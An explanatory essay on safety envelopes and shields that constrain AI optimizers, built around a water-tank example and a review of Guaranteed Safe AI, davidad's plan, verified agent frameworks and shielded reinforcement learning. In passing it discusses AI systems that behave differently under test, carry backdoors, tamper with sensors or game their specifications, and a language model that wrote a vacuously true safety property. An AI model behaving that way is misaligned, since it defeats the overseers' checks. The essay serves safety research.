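An envelope gives its owners a conditional guarantee with three premises:

1. The world model covers what really happens, so the surroundings never behave in a way that the model excludes.
2. The enforcement works as modelled, so only permitted actions take effect.
3. Every effect that matters to the specification passes through the modelled actions.

If all three are true, and the envelope lists at least one action for the system's starting situation, the specification holds regardless of the optimizer's objective, information or learned behavior.

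Suppose the tank's level and setting form one of the 31 states that survived the deletion algorithm. The optimizer can affect the water only by requesting an inflow (premise 3), and the valve ends up at a listed inflow whatever the request was (premise 2). People then draw 0, 1 or 2 units (premise 1). Because of how the engineers built the table, the next state is also one of the 31, so the same reasoning covers every later hour. This reasoning doesn't depend on any facts about the network that made the request.

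### What could support the premises

The evidence for premise 1 has to come from measurement and engineering, because a proof starts from the model and so cannot establish that premise. Ten years of meter readings with no hour above 2 units would support the tank's limit on demand, though a new housing estate could push demand higher. An outlet pipe too narrow to carry more than 2 units an hour would be better evidence, because it enforces the limit however much water people want.

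The model can be imprecise as long as its predictions cover everything that could happen. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be accurate without being exact. The post's other example, a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, is less convincing. The robot trained entirely in simulation, where its developers approximated the soft rubber with three extra springs. It played well enough to beat most people, but nobody had certified how large the simulation's error could be. The example therefore shows that a rough model can support good play, but does not show that the model covers everything the ball might do.

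In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone will soon obtain strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating whole human bodies for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. How much this matters depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving this would not require such a simulation. They also propose an AI system that bounds the risk of harmful use for any given sequence, and Dickson's objection to that proposal seems to me very strong.

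In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that the approach only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. This is true of the tank too, but engineers know how to investigate pipes and water use, and their findings remain valid when the neural network changes.

Doubt about the model also adds up over time. Suppose that in any step the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the proof covers n steps, the specification holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 100,000 per hour, the tank has at least a 91.6% chance of staying in range for a year, but this lower bound falls to about 42% over ten years. The true chances are higher, since a single hour with a demand of 3 does no harm when the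 tank is at level 5. Still, the calculation explains why Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying some systems for a limited period, after which the systems must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

Premise 2 concerns software and hardware, so both proofs and failure records can support it. Engineers could prove that the shield's code always looks up the right list, but they would need tests to find out how often the gauge sticks. Dickson gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Formal verification showed that the program was free of certain internal faults, but it didn't cover short circuits, defective transistors or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software.

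Spare parts help if they fail independently. If each of two gauges is wrong once in 1,000 hours, both will be wrong at the same time only once in a million hours. That figure doesn't hold if a hard frost can freeze both gauges.

Premise 3 is the hardest to test because it requires showing that something doesn't exist. Engineers can make it plausible by design. For example, they can give the network's computer a single output line that carries one of four values and ends at the shield, and an inspector can check this setup. If the network also writes forecasts for the operators, those forecasts are outputs too, and the model has to cover what people do after reading them.

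### Safety while the optimizer is still learning

The hour-by-hour argument holds even if the optimizer is bad. A network with random weights keeps the tank in range just as reliably as a trained one, so the guarantee applies from the first hour of training. A system that learns safety from penalties alone may have to overflow the tank a few times before it learns to avoid overflows.

The enforcement must be in place throughout, and the specification must cover the harm people fear from training. The tank's specification covers only the water level. If training could damage other systems on the waterworks' computers, the owners would need a second specification, with its own model and enforcement.

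### No diagnosis of motives

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testing can't easily rule out that an AI system recognizes the test environment and behaves differently elsewhere. Someone could also give a network a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. The envelope's guarantee still holds in both cases because it applies to every request, including those made for bad reasons.

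davidad took this view of inner misalignment in the questions and answers that he posted below his plan. What matters, he wrote, is the bad behaviour itself, and model checking could rule that out "entirely (relative to the formal specification)", whether the explanation was inner misalignment, deception or something else. Unlike a person trying to interpret a network, he added, a model checker works with all of it and not only the parts that are easiest to understand.

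An example shows what the qualification in brackets leaves open. Suppose the tank's owners train a network to pump when power is cheap, and power is always cheapest at night during training. The network may learn to pump at night regardless of the price. If so, when the supplier makes midday power the cheapest, the network will keep pumping at night and the bill will rise. The proof doesn't rule out this inner misalignment because the specification doesn't cover cost. If the same habit led to a request for an inflow of 2 at level 7 after a setting of 1, the shield would block it.

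So davidad's claim holds only for behaviour that the specification forbids. It also depends on the world model. For example, he expected model checking to exclude tampering with physical sensors, but it can do so only if the world model includes the sensors and the ways a policy could interfere with them.

His method would also give people more information than a shield does. A model checker that finds a violation before deployment can show the owners the run in which it happens. A shield keeps the water equally safe but corrects the request silently, so unless someone records the corrections, the owners may never learn that their network requests a dangerous inflow every night.

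### New optimizers and self-rewriting ones

Because the argument doesn't depend on how the network works, the owners can retrain it daily or replace it with a competitor's product without a new proof. Dalrymple and colleagues see an economic advantage in this. Developers have to pay for thorough testing again with each new system, which tempts them to test less thoroughly. If they can reuse a specification and the method for verifying systems against it, each further system costs much less to check.

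The optimizer may rewrite itself, provided that it can't alter the verifier, the world model or the enforcement. The tank's network could change its weights, architecture or training method, and the shield would treat the new version like the old one. This freedom depends on premises 2 and 3. If the network could write to the memory that holds the table, doing so would be an action that affects the water, and the world model would have to include it.

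Another, much harder approach would let a system rewrite itself only after proving that the new version is good. Somebody has to define "good", and the proof has to cover the new program's behaviour in every situation it might encounter, even if the new program is more complex than the one that wrote the proof. If the rewrite also changes how the system proves things, the proof has to show that the new method is sound. All of this has to be repeated for each rewrite.

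In return, such a proof could show that the rewrite is an improvement. An envelope doesn't guarantee this, so the tank's network might rewrite itself into one that wastes electricity. The owners also need a new proof if they change anything the current one depends on, such as the range of demand or the limits on the tank's level. A more capable optimizer doesn't invalidate the proof, but it may make the premises more likely to fail.

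### A proof for software agents

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that act through software, for example by reading files or calling other programs. Moon and Varshney verify the agentic framework, the ordinary software that receives the AI model's choices and carries them out, but not the model itself. They compare this to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when active control is lost.

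The code is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It represents the AI as a method with no body that returns a value of type *Action*. The verifier has no information about the value except its type, so the proof must hold for every action of that type. Specialists call this "havoc" semantics. The proof treats the AI as a source of arbitrary requests, just as the tank's proof treats the network.

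Two machine-checked refinement proofs connect the specification to the code. The first shows that a detailed model of the framework refines an abstract specification of safe behaviour. The second shows that an executable Dafny program refines the detailed model. Dafny then translates the program into Python, the language it runs in.

The main theorem concerns the first refinement. Let M be the abstract model and I the detailed one. Both accept the same actions. A safety policy Π looks at one step at a time, considering the state before it, the action, the resulting event and the state after it. An event might be the opening of a file. The theorem assumes that:

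1. Every step of M satisfies its policy Π_M, for every possible sequence of actions.
2. The starting states of M and I match.
3. Whenever I takes a step from a matching state, M can take a step with the same action that leads to a matching event and a matching state.
4. For any two matching steps, if the step of M satisfies Π_M, the step of I satisfies Π_I.

Then every step of I satisfies Π_I, whatever chooses the actions. To prove this, Moon and Varshney take any run of I and build a matching run of M, step by step, from the same actions. Every step of the matching run is safe by assumption 1, and the result extends to I by assumption 4. This is the inclusion argument again, with no restriction on the AI's choices.

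A corollary extends the result to the running system if every externally visible effect corresponds to some event in I. Moon and Varshney state this assumption, which is premise 3 in another form, but do not prove it. They recommend supporting it with isolation tools and a review of the small piece of code that passes the AI's choices to the framework.

The method has been applied to PocketFlow, a very small framework that runs an agent as a graph of connected steps. The verified version accepts four kinds of action and enforces three rules. The agent may read files only within one designated folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. If the agent requests anything else, the framework produces an event with no effect.

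This makes PocketFlow easier to handle than the tank, where even leaving the valve alone can cause an overflow. The framework can always refuse and do nothing, so the engineers don't need a deletion algorithm to find states from which a safe action remains. The rules also cover only which requests the framework carries out, not what happens afterwards, so the proof needs hardly any model of the outside world. But this makes the guarantee narrower, because an approved tool may still do damage that the three rules don't mention.

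Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. In four runs on two example agents, Dafny proved everything required, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's graph. Moon and Varshney also ran the translated Python with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events, though this test doesn't prove that it always will. The theorem applies to the detailed model, and nothing formally connects that model to the running system's timing, concurrency or hardware.

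Moon and Varshney's most instructive result came from varying whether the language model could see the framework's code when it wrote the safety property. Normally it couldn't, which kept it from simply describing what the code already did. One example agent retrieves documents, but the specification template had no place for a list of approved documents. Without the code, the language model used the template's list of approved tools to stand for documents, which gave a meaningful rule. With the code, it left the record of tool calls empty, so the rule that every recorded call must be on the approved list was true because there were never any recorded calls.

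Both versions passed Dafny and three quality checks, two of which damaged the proof to see whether verification would then fail. A machine-checked proof can therefore fail to cover the important effect.

The method can't establish some properties at all, such as whether an agent is truthful, because that depends on the meaning of its words. The guarantee also weakens as the list of permitted actions broadens. If one permitted action is "run any command", the proof establishes almost nothing about what the agent can do. Moon and Varshney are right that a more capable AI doesn't weaken their theorem, but PocketFlow is a deliberately minimal framework, and they leave larger ones to future work.

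### Would failure be a flop?

The only failure on Moon and Varshney's list that Dafny detects is a refinement that doesn't hold. An incomplete policy or an effect outside the modelled events can go unnoticed. This matters for davidad's claim that if any of the Open Agency Architecture's four hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment and the attempt will be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

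The claim is most convincing for the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis, because nobody would deploy a policy without a certificate. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) reports that the largest networks researchers could verify grew from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. It adds that model checking for agents trained by reinforcement learning still worked only in simple environments.

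The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis can fail in two ways. People might be unable to build the world model, or to afford to train anything on it, and the project would fail. Or they might build a model that omits something, and the proof could still succeed and the policy could go into use. Kolly and Segerie concede that credal sets help with known uncertainties but not with facts nobody has thought of.

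davidad's design includes AI services that search the world model for courses of events that people would find very surprising. I doubt that these would catch the dangerous kind of error. They can show that the model allows something that never happens, which makes the model too cautious. They can't produce an event that the model excludes. A search through the tank's model would soon find three dry hours in a row, but it would never find an hour with a demand of 3.

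A similar search works better for the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. Other AI services would look for gaps in the specification by finding courses of events that meet it but that people would strongly disapprove of. Kolly and Segerie also report davidad's argument that a partial specification can be enough, just as a person who understands nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. But Kolly and Segerie think relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky when the policy has so much influence.

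The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis could fail in training, where people might see policies run past their time limits. It could also fail after deployment, if a policy stops on time but has already made irreversible changes. In the version that Kolly and Segerie describe, the main policy's time limit might be as short as a week, and people could delete the policy and start again. That would help if the damage were still reversible, but people would not have caught the failure before deployment.

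The claim therefore holds for failures that prevent a certificate from being produced, but davidad gives no comparable reason to expect it to hold when the certificate is valid and the model or specification is wrong. Even a flop could set major AI developers back. Kolly and Segerie think the plan would require them to stop building larger models for at least a year, and that it could collapse if someone developed human-level AI sooner than expected.

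Testing the hypotheses on small prototypes would expose any failures early and cheaply. In a later review, one of the two said that the complete lack of prototypes was the main reason for not recommending more such plans to policymakers. ARIA has since cancelled the strand of Safeguarded AI that would have trained the policies, so the plan has not yet reached the stage where a false certificate could do harm.

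## What does the envelope cost in performance?

An optimizer that must choose from a list can do no better than one that may choose anything. Write J(π) for how well a policy π performs, for example minus the tank's expected electricity bill. Then

best J inside the envelope ≤ best J of any safe policy ≤ best J of any policy at all,

because each group of policies contains the one before it. The gap on the right is the price of safety itself. It exists only where breaking the rules would pay, and engineers cannot close it without changing the specification. The gap on the left is the price of a particular envelope, which may forbid policies that would have been safe. It is zero for every possible objective only if the envelope excludes no safe policy. For one given objective it may be zero anyway, if the excluded policies happen to be no better than the rest.

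Even the most permissive table for a given world model forbids actions that are safe in the real tank if the model includes demands that never occur.

The inequality compares the best policies that exist, but training may not find them, with or without a shield. A shielded learner can therefore beat an unshielded one, and several of those described below did.

### What a crude envelope costs the tank

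Suppose the tank supplies a hospital that never draws less than 1 unit an hour, so demand is always 1 or 2. The deletion algorithm now removes only two states, (1,0) and (9,3), leaving 34 of the 36 safe. The envelope permits the full inflow of 3 up to level 6, while the original table permitted it only up to level 3.

Suppose power is free for one hour while the level is 5 and the last setting was 2. The original table allows an inflow of 1 or 2. The new one also allows 3, which saves the owners from paying to pump the extra unit later. At level 7, both tables forbid an inflow of 3, because two hours with a demand of 1 would then overflow the tank. Every safe controller has to give up that free unit, so the loss comes from the safety requirement itself.

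An envelope can also be crude because of how engineers compute it. Suppose the tank and demand are the same as before, but the software can distinguish only three bands of levels, 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. An inflow is then permissible only if it is safe from every level in the band. The algorithm still finds a safe envelope, but it permits only one inflow for each band (2 at the bottom, 1 in the middle and 0 at the top), which leaves no room for optimization.

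| Model of the tank | Safe states, of 36 | Inflows listed in total | States with a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety rule | 36 | 90 | 36 |
| Demand 1 or 2 | 34 | 72 | 28 |
| Demand 0 to 2 (the original table) | 31 | 57 | 21 |
| Demand 0 to 3 | 28 | 42 | 14 |
| Demand 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Demand 0 to 2, levels in three bands | 24 | 24 | 0 |

A tighter model gives the controller more freedom, but the safety guarantee holds only if the model is true. Suppose the hospital closes for an hour when the level is 6 and the controller has just set the inflow to 3. The level rises to 9 with the valve wide open, and an ordinary demand of 1 in the next hour makes the tank overflow. The original table would have prevented this. Dalrymple and colleagues advise modellers to include too much rather than too little, which lowers performance but makes the model's assumptions more likely to hold.

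### A filter that costs nothing

A maximally permissive strategy includes every winning strategy, so a learner can look for the best one inside it. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) used this idea in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set out to disprove the assumption, still made by many researchers, that overriding a learner's actions must limit what it can achieve. Their safety filter does the job of a shield but works directly on continuous quantities such as position and speed.

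They compare two problems. In the first, a learner must find the best policy among those whose probability of ever failing is exactly zero. In the second, the learner may request anything, but every request goes through the filter, which the learner experiences as part of its surroundings. Their theorem rests on four main assumptions:

1. A perfect filter exists. It leaves every safe action alone and replaces every other action with a safe one.
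2. Every training run starts in a state from which the system can stay safe forever.
3. The rewards and the probabilities of what happens next don't change over time.
4. The rewards are bounded.

Under these assumptions, the system stays safe throughout training with any learning algorithm. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered problem. If the filter stays in place after training, a policy within ε of optimal in the filtered problem also performs within ε of the best safe policy. This last result is new; earlier work on shields had covered convergence.

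A perfect filter replaces every unsafe request with a safe action and leaves safe requests unchanged, so a filtered learner can carry out every safe policy and no others. Its best possible performance therefore equals that of the best safe policy. For the tank, the table with a rule for replacing unsafe requests is a perfect filter if the world model is exact.

The theorem settles the question only for perfect filters and the left-hand gap. It compares the learner with the best *safe* policy, so any performance lost by requiring safety remains. It describes the end result of learning, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work. It also requires a failure probability of zero, so it doesn't cover a town that accepts a 1% risk of overflow.

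Perfect filters are also hard to compute. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard numerical method doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables. They tested their theory on a simulated car that receives more than 40 continuous observations, so they trained neural networks to approximate the filter. In one task the car had to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls, and in the other it had to drive fast along a circle inside a square wall. One version of the filter used a learned estimate of how safe each situation was. The other simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and approved the action only if the car reached a known safe state, such as a standstill.

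The second version allowed no violations in either task, in five training runs each. The first allowed some, though fewer than either of the two methods without a filter. Both filters matched or exceeded the performance of the unfiltered methods, and the simulating filter performed clearly best on the circle. These results are good evidence that an imperfect filter need not severely reduce a learner's performance. They reveal little about how much reward a learner must give up for safety, because the rewards in both tasks lay inside the walls. One of the unfiltered methods also ended a run at the first violation, so its learner lost all later rewards. A fair measurement would need a task in which crashing can increase the learner's reward.

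### First safe, then cheap

Uppaal Stratego, a tool that David, Larsen and colleagues published in 2015, puts the two parts of an envelope design into a single workflow. Ashok, Křetínský and colleagues (2019), in *SOS*, describe the standard steps:

1. The tool takes a model with probabilities and turns it into a game between controller and environment, ignoring the probabilities.
2. It solves the game and obtains a safe strategy that may permit several actions in each situation.
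3. It applies this strategy to the original model, with the probabilities restored.
4. Reinforcement learning then looks for the cheapest strategy among those that remain.

For the tank, the first two steps would produce the table, which has to hold for any sequence of demands. The last two steps would use the town's usual pattern of demand to lower the average electricity bill. Rare dry hours limit the controller's allowed actions but hardly affect its optimization objective.

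*Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) applies the tool to a model of a real pond near Aarhus in Denmark. The pond holds back rainwater from the streets so that dirt can settle before the water flows into a stream. For safety, the pond must never overflow. This conflicts with the aim of keeping the water high so that more dirt settles. The existing outlet releases up to 95 litres a second. Once an hour, the controller could choose a quarter of that flow, the same flow or one and a half times as much. The test covered three days with five spells of rain, whose timing and intensity could differ from the forecast by about 10%.

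| Water level at the start | Cost with the fixed outlet | Cost with the learned controller | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 2,945 | 2,409 | −18% |
| 100 cm | 2,026 | 2,480 | +22% |
| 150 cm | not reported | no safe strategy found | – |

At 100 cm, the fixed outlet let the pond overflow in one of ten simulated runs, and the learned controller kept the water lower to prevent this. The movable outlet could have imitated the fixed one by staying at its middle setting, so the best unrestricted controller would have a cost of at most about 2,026. Safety and any shortfall in learning together added at least 22% to that. The same estimate isn't possible for an empty pond, because the controller gained there from being able to move the outlet, and an unrestricted one might have gained more.

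Goorden and colleagues combined the two steps in this experiment. They asked the tool for the optimal strategy among those whose runs end the three days with no recorded overflow. They regard the two formulations as equivalent because overflow time can only increase, but the experiment doesn't test a separate envelope.

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, computed separate envelopes, or shields, and found two avoidable losses in performance. One depends on when the shield is added. In a cruise-control task, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing, and a lower score was better. Learners that trained without a shield and received one only afterwards averaged 11,371 when the shield chose at random among the safe replacements, and 10,768 when it chose replacements that kept the score low. A learner that trained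 with the shield from the start scored 6,912, about 39% below the first figure. The shield was the same in each case, and the scores differed because the other learners' plans depended on actions that the shield later blocked.

Making a shield intervene less doesn't necessarily improve performance. When Brorholt and colleagues chose replacement actions to minimize interventions, the interventions fell by 15%, but the cost rose by 4%.

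The other loss comes from the grid the method uses to divide continuous states into cells. It treats each cell as a whole, like the software that reads the tank's level in bands. For an industrial oil pump, the algorithm classified the starting state as unsafe on a grid of about 280,000 cells, so it found no strategy. With 1.1 million cells it found one, but the computation took 32 minutes instead of 3.

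Brorholt and colleagues saved time by giving up the proof. They simulated a few starting points in each grid cell to estimate which cells the system could reach next. For a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in motion, sampling took 19 minutes. A method that covers every possible outcome took 41 hours on the same grid, and with a coarser time step it ran for more than 24 hours before wrongly rejecting the starting state. The shields built by sampling had no violations in a million test episodes, which is strong statistical evidence but not a guarantee. Engineers can therefore recover some performance by using more computation or by accepting a weaker claim about safety.

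### Allowing some risk for the sake of progress

In many settings no action is free of risk, and a shield that insists on perfect safety would block everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead. For every action they calculate the smallest probability of a violation that any later behaviour could achieve. The shield then permits an action if

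δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. If the safest action carries a risk of 2%, a δ of 0.5 permits risks of up to 4% and a δ of 0.25 permits up to 8%.

The operator can change δ while the system runs, because the risks are already in a lookup table. Jansen and colleagues use this to deal with stalled progress. If the system stops getting closer to its goal, the shield lowers δ slightly to permit more actions. When progress resumes, δ returns to its old value.

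This rule always allows at least one action, but it doesn't limit the total risk. The calculation assumes that the system will behave as safely as possible after the current step, and a series of barely acceptable choices can break that assumption. Jansen and colleagues considered assuming the worst about later choices, but such a shield might allow no action. Lowering δ has no effect where a risk-free action exists. At level 7 after a setting of 1, the tank's inflows of 0 and 1 are risk-free, so every δ above 0 forbids an inflow of 2, even if its risk is only 1%.

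They tested the shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots while ghosts give chase. It looked ten steps ahead, and the learner trained for 300 games. The figures are averages over that training:

| Maze and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without | Games won with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
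| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

In a simulated warehouse, a forklift truck had to deliver packages without hitting other trucks. Shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

So the shield improved performance by a wide margin. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the unshielded learners were still far from the best policy after 300 games, mainly because the ghosts kept catching them, which loses 500 points each time. The win rates also show a limit of looking only ten steps ahead, since three or four ghosts can take longer than that to surround the player. We can't tell from the scores how much loosening δ contributed, because every shield in the tests used it.

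Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, use a shield that removes unsafe actions and any action that can't be part of an optimal solution. This shrinks the envelope without lowering the best J inside it, so the learner has fewer policies to search. They report faster learning in three standard test environments.

This works only if people know which actions can never be optimal. Politowicz and colleagues ask the designer to list those actions along with the unsafe ones, and to give unsafe actions the lowest possible reward so that they can't be optimal either. The list needn't cover every situation, because the learner is supposed to generalize from those it does. But in situations the list doesn't cover, the shield blocks nothing, and safety depends on what the learner has learned. Their analysis covers only environments in which each action has one definite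 result, so it doesn't apply to the tank.

Mixing performance rules with safety rules in the envelope has another drawback. If the tank's owners ruled out large inflows during the evening because evening power had always been expensive, a new tariff could make those inflows the best choice while the envelope still forbade them. An envelope that contains only safety rules avoids this problem.

### When nothing useful is permitted

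If the engineers allow for a demand of 4 in any hour, the deletion algorithm removes all 36 states. The valve supplies at most 3 units, so a long enough run of such hours would empty the tank from any level. Nobody could certify a controller under that model, even if a demand of 4 had never occurred. Nobody could certify one for the pond that started at 150 cm either, but the operators at least learned from that result that they might have to act downstream.

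An AI system that can safely do nothing fails less noticeably, because it still satisfies its specification by doing nothing. In an online comment, davidad called this paralysis "the most likely failure mode" of his approach. Fewer actions pass verification when the verifier has to consider worse cases, and a powerful system in an open world has many bad cases.

davidad thought that some valuable and ambitious tasks could avoid paralysis. His example was robots that install solar panels without harming animals or making irreversible changes to existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. These restrictions make the proof easier because the robots' effects are mostly local and physical, and the script removes most of the need to model what a conversation might lead to. davidad conceded that such tasks fall short of ending the acute risk period, which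 is what he designed the Open Agency Architecture to do.

A specification can also require some useful results. In a comment on prohibitions against violating people's boundaries, davidad pointed out that failing to help someone breaks no such rule, so he wanted to add a handful of constructive goals, such as providing clean water and food. The tank's specification already includes such a goal, because the lower limit of 1 requires the controller to keep supplying water. With only the upper limit, the controller could close the valve for good. But constructive goals also make it harder to find any policy that meets the whole specification. A demand of 4, for example, is a problem only because of the lower limit.

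He also discussed a system that gets locked into some least harmful path. Such a system would narrow the future far more than is needed to keep risk at an acceptable level, for which his example was one catastrophe per millennium. A specification that sets a risk threshold allows more courses of action than an instruction to minimize harm.

### ARIA's economic bar

An envelope can give up only so much performance before developers abandon it. Dalrymple's first thesis for Safeguarded AI set the bar at keeping more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI, with a wait of less than 15 years before superhuman AI is safe to use freely.

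Both figures come from a simple game in which two developers each choose safe or mainstream methods. If the safe methods earn too little for too long, each developer does better with mainstream methods, whatever the other does. If the safe methods earn enough and the wait is short, each does best by using them as long as the other does too. Dalrymple estimated that people expected safe methods to bring about 3% of the value, with a wait of 30 years. He hoped that a successful programme would change those expectations to 6% and 13 years.

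The bar can be so low because the loss is temporary. In the thesis's worked example, developers get 16.9% of the value for ten years and all of it afterwards. At a discount rate of 5.33% a year, they keep about 66% of the total. If they instead got 5% for 15 years, they would keep about 49%, so developers who only just met the bar would give up roughly half of their potential earnings. Whether they would agree to that depends on how likely they think an accident is, and the thesis only assumes a "minimally confident" value for the model's unknown probabilities.

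The 5% includes the losses from requiring safety, from using a crude envelope and from imperfect training. It would also be hard to measure, since nobody knows the potential value of unconstrained AI. The programme set a more practical standard for its demonstrations. A certified controller for a complex system would have to outperform uncertified baselines and cope better with adverse events, at least in simulation. This is consistent with the inequality because existing controllers are rarely the best possible. A certified controller could run an electricity grid better than today's operators and still perform worse than an uncertified one with the same data and training.

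The thesis gives targets and no measurements, and ARIA cancelled the strand that would have trained the controllers.

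## What can the optimizer still do wrong inside the envelope?

If the tank's world model is correct, the shield never fails, and the network has no other way to reach the valve, the level stays between 1 and 9 whatever the network's objective. The guarantee covers nothing else, and an optimizer can do a good deal of damage even with only the listed inflows.

### Bad results from permitted actions

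Suppose demand is 1 every hour, the level is 5 and the last setting was 1. The network requests inflows of 2, 1, 0 and 1, then repeats the cycle. The level moves between 5 and 6, every request is on the list, and the stiff valve turns 8,760 times a year. The shield never intervenes, because the specification doesn't cover wear.

An optimizer can do the wrong thing inside the envelope without anyone intending it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game *Coastrunners*. The program maximized its score by travelling in a small circle to hit a single boost instead of completing the race, which the rules of the game allowed.

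Such objectives may be unavoidable. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't translate everything they want into a formal objective, and that training wouldn't produce a system that fully satisfies the objective anyway. They divide the system's shortfall on the formal objective into three parts. The network may be unable to represent the best rule, its training data may differ from the conditions it meets later, and training may stop before it finds the best rule the network could represent. None of these parts can be negative, and in practice all three are above zero.

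That argument shows that a trained network almost surely falls short of its objective, but a small shortfall might only add a few pounds to the tank's electricity bill. Maier and colleagues argue, however, that strong optimization plausibly turns such shortfalls into serious failures, up to an irreversible loss of control. An envelope limits this danger only for the harms its specification covers.

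Harm to people's minds is especially hard to cover. davidad hoped to base part of a specification on people's boundaries, but he saw that an advertisement could exploit someone's habits without crossing a boundary if its effect resembled ordinary human influence. He called this a weak point and wanted additional criteria for psychological harm. One option he mentioned was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Supervisory AIs in a sandbox would reject any action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. Those supervisors would need to be reliable, because the kind of proof used for the tank can't establish whether a message is meaningful.

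The owners can add a rule once they notice a problem. For example, a limit of ten valve movements a day would protect the valve, but it would also add a counter to the state and shorten some of the lists.

### Properties that only a set of runs can have

Some requirements can't be expressed as rules about what a single run may contain, so the inclusion argument doesn't cover them. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) study what they call hyperproperties, which are requirements on a system's whole set of possible runs.

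Confidentiality is the standard example. Suppose the network knows a secret bit, s, which is 1 if the hospital is treating a head of state tonight and 0 if it isn't. At level 7 after a setting of 1, the envelope and the network might follow these rules:

- Envelope: set the inflow to 0 or 1.
- Network: set the inflow to s.

The envelope permits every run that the network can produce, yet anyone who sees the valve learns the secret, s. The envelope's rule allows both inflows whatever s is, so it satisfies the requirement "the possible inflows do not depend on s". The network violates this requirement because it refines the envelope by removing some of the permitted runs, which makes the possible inflows depend on s.

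Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, calls a step of this kind the Refinement Paradox. McIver and Morgan see no real paradox in it, because refinement preserves only some properties. For example, a fast program can have a slow refinement.

Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly the "subset-closed" hyperproperties, meaning those where, if a set of runs has the property, every subset does too. Requirements on average behaviour fail this test. Suppose half of a town's many tanks settle at level 3 and half at level 7, so the average reserve is 5. If every network switches to the lowest listed inflow, the average falls to 3, even though every move is still allowed.

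Fairness across cases can fail in another way. A water company, for example, might be required to give two households with the same needs the same ration, wherever they live. Refinement only removes possible runs, so it can't create a new unequal pair, and if the envelope meets this requirement, any refinement of it will too. But an envelope that allows two possible rations for each household doesn't meet the requirement, so the optimizer can give the households different rations without leaving the envelope.

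A check on each run can also miss a harm that builds up across runs. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that splits a secret into several shares and reveals one share at a time. A single run may not reveal the secret, but someone who collects the shares from enough runs can reconstruct it.

The simplest of several ways engineers can deal with this is to substitute a stricter rule for single runs. Clarkson and Schneider note that they can limit the longest response time in each run instead of the average over all runs. The town could similarly require every tank to stay at or above 5. This would forbid many harmless runs, and it might leave no safe controller with the tank's present valve and range of demand.

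They could also compare runs directly. If a fixed number of runs is always enough to expose a violation, a verifier can model that many copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary safety property of the combination. For the secret at the hospital, it could start two tanks that differ only in s, give both the same demand and check that their valves always move together. But if the verifier treats each network's choices as arbitrary, as it does elsewhere, the valves can differ in the first hour and the check fails. The check can succeed only if the envelope leaves no visible choice or the verifier examines the network itself.

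Morgan solves this by changing what counts as a refinement. He tracks a "shadow", the set of values that the secret could still have, given everything an observer has seen. A refinement may enlarge this set but not shrink it. At first the tank's shadow is {0, 1}. Setting the inflow to s reduces it to the one true value, so the step is no longer a valid refinement. Morgan assumes that the observer knows the program, sees which steps it takes and remembers every earlier visible value, so overwriting a leaked secret doesn't repair the leak. He used the method to prove a small cryptographic protocol correct.

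*Pop-Refinement* (Coglio, 2025) narrows a description of the acceptable programs, rather than a set of runs, until one program remains. This can preserve hyperproperties, but the result is explicit code. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys ways to check and monitor systems against hyperproperties and to synthesize systems that satisfy them. Even with these methods, we still have to account for how an opaque network uses a secret it has received.

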